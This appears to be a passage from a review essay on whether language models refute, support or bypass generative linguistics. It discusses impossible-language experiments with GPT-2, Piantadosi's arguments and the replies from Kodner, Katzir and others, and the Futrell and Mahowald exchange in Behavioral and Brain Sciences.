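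Bolhuis and colleagues cite this study as evidence that language models do not distinguish normal English from reversed English. They leave out that the backward networks had higher perplexity at every size, both on the abstracts and on other new text. The backward networks' judgments of which abstracts were hard also correlated less with those of the human experts (0.05 against 0.13). The perplexity result is not decisive, because perplexity depends on how the text is divided into tokens, and each direction had its own set of tokens. But the test on abstracts measures knowledge of neuroscience, which is a poor guide to how easily a network learns a language.

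### Beyond English

If GPT-2 learns real languages more easily than altered ones, it should do so in languages other than English. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) trained GPT-2 networks on Wikipedia text in nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and on six altered versions of each. The real language was easier to learn in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, when chance alone would give about 27.

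The total hides a pattern:

| Alteration | Languages in which the real version was easier |
|---|---|
| Swapping each pair of neighbouring tokens | 8 of 9 |
| Reversing the whole sentence | 2 of 9 |
| Swapping only the first and third tokens | 2 of 9 |
| The other three alterations together | 16 of 27 |

Most of the failures come from reversing sentences, which keeps their syntactic trees intact, and from swapping two tokens in each sentence. The swap does break up phrases, however, so a learner with a strong preference for structure should have more trouble learning the swapped version. That version was slightly easier for GPT-2 in most cases.

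Many of the curves were almost identical, so small differences in training could change which one was lower. Ziv, Lan and Chemla concede that their choices, such as leaving out the gradual increase in learning rate that Kallini and colleagues used, might have changed the results. They reply that a measure meant to explain why some languages exist and others don't should not be so sensitive to such choices. That seems right for the nearly identical curves, but less convincing for the shuffled languages, where the gaps are large.

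In their earlier paper on language models as proxies, Ziv and colleagues tested a different transformer on four languages. Reversing part of each sentence made English, Italian and Russian harder for the model, while swapping the first and third tokens made all four languages easier. They also found that real English was harder than Italian or Russian altered by adding a marker three tokens after each verb. This comparison across languages is weaker evidence, because perplexity also depends on a language's word forms and on how varied its texts are. A real language could have a higher perplexity than an altered one without being harder to acquire.

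Other tests have given results between these extremes. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-2 on 12 languages. It tended to learn the real ones better than the impossible ones, but its perplexity did not always separate the two. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) compared GPT-2 with recurrent networks. GPT-2 learned reversed English less well than normal English, whereas the recurrent networks showed little difference. In another of their languages, the position of the negative depended on whether the number of words was odd or even. On the BabyLM text, GPT-2 learned this language almost as well as English. Wang and Ma trained each network only once, so small differences mean little. Still, the difference between the architectures suggests that Mitchell and Bowers's findings may not carry over to transformers.

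### Counting words or using structure

Hunter's main objection is that none of Kallini and colleagues' comparisons tests the contrast linguists care about. In the control language the marker comes right after the verb, and in the counting language it comes four words later. A learner that preferred short distances would find the control language easier, even if it had no preference for rules that use structure.

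He proposes comparing the counting rule with a structural rule that also moves the marker away from the verb, for example to the end of the verb's object:

| Four words after the verb | After the verb's object |
|---|---|
| He clean the bookshelf with glee SG | He clean the bookshelf SG with glee |
| He clean it with a big SG red broom | He clean it SG with a big red broom |
| He clean the bookshelf that is SG messy | He clean the bookshelf that is messy SG |

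In the structural version, the distance between verb and marker varies with the length of the object. If GPT-2 still learned this version more easily, that would be evidence of a preference for structure. If it learned the counting version more easily, that would support Chomsky's criticism. Hunter admits that building such a language would require deciding what counts as the object in cases that linguists dispute, such as "look up the number".

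He also considers placing the marker by counting four words from the end of the subject, and comparing that with the original control. This avoids most of the disputes about objects, but the control's marker would always follow a verb, while the counted marker could follow any kind of word. The control might then be easier just because its marker is easier to predict.

In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025), Kallini and Potts accept Hunter's pairs as candidates for further tests. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) points out that Hunter's objection leaves open whether models have the asymmetry. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on question formation, in which transformers learned either a structural rule or a word-order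 rule, depending on their training.

### Must a model of human language fail at impossible ones?

Bowers and Mitchell find it unsurprising that transformers fail on some languages, because any learner that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. They argue that success on languages people cannot acquire would matter more, because it would show that transformers are not an adequate model of human language learning.

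This is a good argument against treating a transformer as a complete model of a child, but Futrell and Mahowald do not treat it as one. They say that models need not share all human biases to be informative, and that what models learn easily or with difficulty can show which biases help in learning language. The argument also requires that people cannot acquire the languages in question, but Musso's participants learned the ones they were taught.

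Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull also overstated their case when they called the models "unlimited" in what they can learn. If the usual conjecture about circuits is right, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot recognise even some simple languages. In one such language, each letter stands for a way of rearranging five cups, and a string belongs if it returns them to their starting order. But this limit differs from the human one, because a transformer can still easily handle rules that count four tokens.

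If counting rules are learnable, something else has to explain why no known language uses them. In both papers, Ziv and his co-authors mention the possibility that small differences in ease of learning add up over generations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in every generation 2 percent of the speakers who still used a counting rule switched to a structural one. After 100 generations, only about 13 percent would still use the counting rule. On this account, a weak preference is enough, and humans might never speak a language with a counting rule even if they could learn one.

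Hunter describes the conventional view in generative linguistics differently. On that view, counting languages do not arise and then die out, because no child would ever develop one. Evidence about children is therefore more relevant than evidence about adults. According to *A promise of LLMs*, children dramatically change languages that violate linguistic universals, in ways that restore common patterns, and language models seem to prefer such patterns less strongly than people do. But many of these universals are word-order tendencies, and children's preference for them does not show that children would reject a counting rule.

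Musso's experiment found little difference in how well participants learned real and invented rules, but it did find a difference in brain activity. Kallini and colleagues looked for a comparable difference inside transformers by exchanging internal vectors between sentences with singular and plural subjects. The control network and the networks that counted all used the same mechanism, though the control network learned it earliest. Information about the subject's number stayed at the subject until about the third layer, then moved to the last token before the marker. This is the reverse of Musso's result, and it fits Bolhuis and colleagues' view that models treat the two kinds of language alike. But each network learned only one language, whereas Musso's participants learned both real and invented rules. Training a single network on both kinds of rule would make a fairer comparison.

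Kallini and Potts propose changing the models until they better separate possible from impossible languages. Current transformers have, in effect, perfect memory for long stretches of text, and reducing it might strengthen their bias towards keeping related words together. But a shorter memory would not necessarily favour rules based on structure over rules based on counting words, because a marker four words after the verb is always close to it, while a marker after the verb's object can be any distance away.

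## Do language models refute, support or bypass generative linguistics?

Language models have not refuted generative linguistics, but they have made it harder to defend the claim that no general-purpose learner could acquire a grammar. Generative linguists also make claims about what the grammar is like, such as that Merge builds it. A model that handled language well and was shown not to use such a grammar would cast doubt on those claims, but researchers don't yet know how large models handle language. Linguists also disagree about what a theory of language should do, and no experiment will settle that disagreement.

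### The case for refutation

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi started the current dispute in 2023 with a draft that he later published as a chapter. Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Generative linguists said that learning a language requires innate principles, such as binary branching and constraints on islands.
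2. Engineers built none of these principles into language models.
3. The models nevertheless learned to write grammatical text and do well on tests of syntax.
4. So the principles are unnecessary, and the approach that insisted on them was mistaken.

He also counts a trained model as a theory of language, because he regards fitting parameters as a way of comparing theories. Suppose a physicist does not know whether gravity weakens with the distance r or with its square. She can put both laws into one formula:

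F = α/r + (1 − α)/r²

At distance 2 the formula gives 0.25 + 0.25α. If the measured force there is 0.25, α must be 0 and the inverse-square law is correct. Piantadosi thinks that training a language model selects a theory in the same way, but with billions of parameters and a vastly larger space of theories.

But the physicist knows what α = 0 means because she wrote both laws into the formula, whereas nobody can yet tell from a language model's weights which theory of English they encode. Piantadosi agrees that finding out will take more scientific work, although he is sure the theory is "in there".

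This ignorance weakens the step from 3 to 4. Nobody built binary branching into the models, but training could have produced something equivalent. Piantadosi allows that models may contain computations similar to the principles that govern reflexives and pronouns, yet considers it extremely unlikely that these have the form generative syntax predicts. His reason is how the models were designed, not what researchers have found inside them. (Marcolli, Berwick and Chomsky drew the opposite moral from the design, that attention is compatible with Merge, though random weights are compatible with it too.)

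His criticism of generative linguists' methods does not depend on how the models work internally. When he wrote, a version of GPT-2 scored nearly 90 percent on SyntaxGym, a public collection of syntactic tests, and nobody seemed to have entered a minimalist grammar. Chesi concedes this and wants his colleagues to formalise their theories and evaluate them on shared data. He also thinks the better theory is the one that captures more data with fewer instructions. By his estimate, a program with Merge and a vocabulary of 300,000 words takes up about 5.5 megabytes, while GPT-3 takes up about 350 gigabytes. But his program puts no conditions on Merge, so it would combine any words in any way, and the comparison will be meaningful only when a grammar that small also passes the tests.

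### Is a trained model a theory?

Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, reply that a scientific theory has to explain, whereas a language model only predicts. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the motions of the planets quite accurately by adding circles to circles, but it was wrong. They add that two systems can behave alike but work differently. If a digital clock and an analogue clock looked the same from outside, someone who had opened only the digital one would be wrong to conclude that the other was digital too.

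Piantadosi, answering a similar objection, grants that matching behaviour does not prove a matching mechanism, but says that science rarely offers such proof and that successful predictions still raise our confidence in a theory. That is right, though how much they should raise it depends on how easily a different mechanism could have produced the same behaviour. Kodner and colleagues give two reasons to expect a different mechanism in this case: neuroscientists doubt that brains learn by backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, and no person remembers the last several thousand words exactly, as a transformer can.

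Children also often say "feeled" for "felt", but very rarely make the reverse mistake of inventing an irregular form, such as "wang" as the past tense of "wing". According to Kodner and colleagues, neural networks had failed for decades to reproduce this asymmetry. The modern studies they cite date from 2019 to 2023 and concern word forms, so they provide little evidence about the syntax of current models.

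Roni Katzir, in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, also rejects Piantadosi's claim. Ziv and colleagues, who include Katzir, set out the main objections, one of which concerns the distinction between competence and performance. "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" is hard to understand, and each further level of nesting makes such sentences harder. "John ate apple the" isn't hard in this way, but it is ungrammatical. A theory that separates grammar from working memory explains the difference, since the grammar allows the first sentence and memory fails on it. Ziv and colleagues see no such division in language models.

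*How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025), which opened a larger debate, argues that the distinction between competence and performance can be drawn for a neural network too, for instance between the information in its vectors and how well a simple classifier extracts it. Futrell and Mahowald add that linguists never observe competence in people either, and infer it from what people do. This shows that the distinction can be applied to models, but not that it explains the same facts about them as about people. It would do so only if models got better at deep nesting when they had more room to compute, while still rejecting "John ate apple the".

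Katzir's side also objects that people can tell a correct sentence from a likely one, while a model supplies only likelihoods. Futrell and Mahowald themselves give an example. GPT-2 assigns "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, making the ungrammatical string about 64 times as probable. They attribute this to the rarer words in the second string, an influence that minimal pairs are meant to remove. Ziv and colleagues also use minimal pairs but deny that the results amount to a notion of correctness. Both sides could accept evidence that something inside a model tracks grammaticality separately from likelihood. Such evidence would answer the objection, and Ziv and colleagues grant that researchers might find it.

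### How much must a learner bring?

Kodner and colleagues estimate that a child hears at most about ten million words a year. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take 30,000 years to hear at that rate. Piantadosi agrees that the gap is huge, but he suspects that most of the text teaches models about meaning and the world, not syntax. He predicted that small changes in design would let models learn from amounts of text closer to what a child hears.

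The results so far support him only in part. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026), the best entries in the BabyLM Challenge came close to much larger models on tests of grammar and understanding, but many of them trained on the same text hundreds or thousands of times. The transformers that Yang, Bisazza and colleagues trained on up to 100 million words stayed near chance on question formation.

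Kodner and colleagues also argue that any learner that succeeds with a child's data must start with a restricted set of hypotheses. They rely on mathematical proofs that no method can learn every computable pattern from every kind of data with a feasible amount of data and computing time. Piantadosi had cited a 2007 proof by Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi that an ideal learner can find the right grammar among all possible computations. But that learner performs calculations no computer could complete, and the proof assumes that the data come from a computable random process.

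Piantadosi replies that searching a large space of hypotheses need not require much data, since each bit of information can rule out half of them. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one hypothesis among a million. This is a fair point about data, but it doesn't account for the computing time needed to find the remaining hypothesis.

Both sides accept that a learner needs biases. Piantadosi says that "relatively unconstrained" would have described language models better than "unconstrained". Kodner and colleagues ask what such biases are, if not some form of Universal Grammar, the generative linguists' name for the innate basis of language. Piantadosi answers that Universal Grammar was supposed to be innate, specific to language and roughly of the form that Chomsky described. His answer seems better, because if any bias counted, every learner would have a Universal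 Grammar, and we would learn nothing about children from the claim that they have one.

### Models as stand-ins for another theory

Ziv and colleagues think there is a more defensible way to use language models against generative linguistics, which they call the Proxy View. On this view, a model stands in for a theory of the human mind but is not itself one. The theory would have weaker linguistic biases than generative grammar but would include, for example, a proper distinction between competence and performance. It is usually hard to work out what a mind that fits such a theory would learn from a given body of text, so researchers can train a model on the text instead. If the model learns a pattern, such a mind might too, and there is less reason to think that the pattern is innate.

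The paper found no support for the Proxy View in its own tests. Most of the models failed on parasitic gaps and related constructions, including GPT-2, whose training text would take a child 730 years to hear. The choice of test words makes these failures weak evidence, however. The paper's main objection is that nobody has stated the alternative theory, so generative linguists cannot compare how well it and their own theory explain the facts.

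It is reasonable to ask anyone who offers a language model as a rival account of human language what the model stands in for. The question matters less for someone who only wants to show that an innate bias isn't necessary. If a linguist claims that no learner without innate knowledge of structure could acquire a certain rule from certain data, one such learner that acquires it from that data refutes the claim, whether or not the learner stands in for anything.

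### Showing what is possible

Suzuki and Sugawara develop this idea using the philosophy of science. They distinguish explanations of how something could happen from explanations of how it actually happens. Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation is an example of the first. Two kinds of pieces sit on a grid, and each moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board becomes segregated even when this threshold is only about a third. The model is not a realistic picture of a city, but it undermined the belief that segregation must result from strong racial prejudice.

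In the same way, they argue, a language model can undermine the belief that a certain innate bias is necessary, even if the model works nothing like a brain. Many claims in generative linguistics are about what is necessary or impossible, so this would be a real contribution. *Language Models as Models of Language (2024)* similarly recommends testing linguistic hypotheses with models trained in realistic conditions.

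How much a model shows depends on the exact claim it is tested against:

- If the claim is that no general-purpose learner can arrive at the structural question rule from ambiguous examples, the small transformers that Ahuja and colleagues trained are a counterexample.
- If the claim is that no such learner can do so from what a child hears, there is no counterexample yet.
- If the claim is that nothing can have a human language without Merge, a counterexample would need to command a language and also lack Merge, and nobody has shown that a large model lacks it.

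To explain how human language works, a model would also have to receive the kind of input people receive, predict how they behave, and have internal states that correspond to those of a brain about as well as one person's brain corresponds to another's. Suzuki and Sugawara say that some object-recognition networks meet these conditions for vision, but that language models do not meet them for language. For instance, the models underestimate how much trouble people have with sentences that mislead them at first, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell". A 2021 study that Piantadosi cites found that transformers could predict nearly all the explainable variation in the brain's responses to sentences. But a later reanalysis traced much of this success to simple properties such as sentence length and word position.

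Their distinction also explains why researchers disagree about whether a model's successes or its failures are more informative. Piantadosi chooses successes, because a success shows that some network can do the task, whereas a failure may not recur in a later network. Kodner and colleagues choose failures, because a failure shows that this particular model isn't a good model of the mind, whereas a success might come from a shortcut. Each is right about a different question, since successes are better evidence of what is possible and failures of whether a given model works as people do.

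Suzuki and Sugawara are a little unfair in accusing Kodner and colleagues of dismissing language models for not explaining how the mind works. Kodner and colleagues accept that models can provide "existence proofs", but doubt that the usual tests show whether a model has succeeded. They found that in BLiMP's subject-verb pairs, the subject is right next to the verb two-thirds of the time, and in the rest it is always the leftmost noun. A model that made every verb agree with the leftmost noun would get a perfect score without representing any hierarchy.

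### Usage-based or generative?

Futrell and Mahowald reject both Piantadosi's conclusion and the view that models are irrelevant to linguistics, but they think the models' success favours the usage-based tradition. Usage-based linguists hold that grammar emerges from the statistics of language use and from remembered phrases, and that its rules can be matters of degree. Critics long objected that this kind of learning could never yield rich hierarchical structure. Language models learn from the distribution of words and acquire at least some of that structure, so Futrell and Mahowald call them a "proof of concept" for the usage-based view.

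McCoy agrees that models provide this support but thinks they can also support generative theories. His evidence is the meta-learning experiments, which gave a network the biases of a generative theory. The network could still learn languages that the theory ruled out, but with more difficulty, so those languages became improbable rather than impossible. McCoy suggests describing the result either as a mixture of the two traditions or as a single system that looks discrete in an idealised description and gradual in a detailed one. He also points out that Optimality Theory, an influential generative framework based on ranked constraints, was itself inspired by neural networks.

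Futrell and Mahowald accept in their 2026 reply that models might succeed because they have learned generative structures. They would call it "a striking victory for generativism" if a learner with few built-in biases turned out to have learned the structures linguists propose. But they regard this as a hypothesis to test, whereas learning from word distributions has already succeeded. A connectionist from the 1980s could feel vindicated by today's models, but a generative linguist of the time could not.

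This is a fair description of who predicted what. But usage-based linguistics is a theory of people as well as of what statistics can achieve, so the description does not show how people learn. McCoy's networks do not show that either, because the researchers built the theory into them. They do show that researchers can build a model from a neural network without taking the usage-based side.

### The exchange in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*

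The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* publishes long articles with responses from other researchers. Futrell and Mahowald's article received 25 commentaries from linguists, psychologists, neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists, including Lupyan, McCoy, Bolhuis and colleagues, Bowers and Mitchell, Kallini and Potts, and Goodale and Mascarenhas.

They described their position as a middle way, and some commentators agreed, including the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who called it "a compelling middle path". But Jeffrey Heinz, one of Kodner's co-authors in 2023, and Jon Rawski wrote that this "centrism is an illusion". Referring to the article's two characters, a linguist called Norm and an engineer called Claudette, they wrote that Claudette is inviting Norm to dinner, "and Norm is on the menu". Lupyan went further than the article in the other direction, writing that if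 a model can use language well without conforming to minimalist syntax, "so much the worse for minimalist syntax".

A more cautious group accepted that the models behave impressively but doubted that this reveals how people process language. Philip Resnik imagined aliens who learn to write by reading everything humans have ever written, and asked why their brains should work like ours. He compared sharks, which find prey by sensing electric fields, with dolphins, which use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answered that scientists who were dolphins would still learn a great deal from sharks, because they would find out which features of their own method are unnecessary for hunting. Resnik could accept this, since it is again a point about what is possible.

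In their reply of April 2026, Futrell and Mahowald conceded several things:

- Models have not matched linguistic theory in giving explanatory descriptions of human language.
- The syntactic structures inside models can be wrong, and models do not always generalise as people seem to.
- Research has concentrated too much on written English, and their own article too much on syntax.
- Learning from text alone leaves out the goals for which people communicate.

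Futrell and Mahowald did not accept that these shortcomings are permanent. As a warning, they recalled Steven Pinker and Alan Prince's 1988 criticism of an early network that learned past tenses. Much of it was about the network's odd way of representing sounds. The criticism was correct, but later networks dropped that representation. Futrell and Mahowald also kept their main claim, that the biases people need to learn language may be softer and less specific to language than generative linguists assumed. Rawski and Heinz had questioned whether general biases can be separated from specific ones, since a network's biases depend on its architecture. Futrell and Mahowald replied that by this standard every learner would be specialised, much as Piantadosi had replied about Universal Grammar.

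The two sides agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests. Kodner and colleagues argued in 2023 that researchers need a separate theory of language even to tell whether a model has learned one. Futrell and Mahowald now say much the same. Their experiments used filler-gap dependencies, case marking and other linguistic concepts, and they wrote that none of that work would have been possible without linguistics.

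### What linguistics is for

Chomsky once asked readers to imagine replacing a physics department with a computer that watches endless videos of what happens outside the window. The computer might predict the next scene better than any physicist, he said, but nobody would understand anything better. Piantadosi answers that some systems may have no theory simple enough for people to grasp. No simple theory explains the price of a particular share on a particular day, and language "might just be like that". He also doubts that Chomsky's explanations are very deep. Chomsky says people have Merge because it is the simplest operation, but he does not compare it with other simple systems that can also build hierarchical structure.

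On this question Futrell and Mahowald side with the generative linguists. They reject the idea that language is too complicated to explain and say that linguistic theory contains the best available account of what speakers know. Lupyan cares about whether someone can do things with language, such as persuade others or work with them, and considers a theory of syntax useful as far as it helps to explain that. No test score could show that he or Chomsky is wrong about this, because they want a theory to explain different things.

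Generative linguists also disagree about what is at stake. Chesi thinks his field must become more rigorous to survive. Ramchand (2025), in her reply, objects that he never directly defines the generative grammar whose end he discusses. Hao (2025), in *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*, thinks the crisis has little to do with rigour and reflects generative linguists' limited social ambitions.

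Futrell and Mahowald compare formal theories of language to Mendel's laws of inheritance, which biologists kept after they discovered DNA. They were replying to Goodale and Mascarenhas, who had defended the study of how meanings combine without regard to what individual words mean. A generative linguist can welcome the comparison, since Mendel found his laws without knowing anything about DNA. But Futrell and Mahowald add that if formal structure is at the heart of linguistic competence, researchers should be able to find it in any system that has that competence, including a language model. Someone who studies the human language faculty has no reason to accept this, because a structure could be essential to how people use language and still be missing from a machine that uses language in another way.
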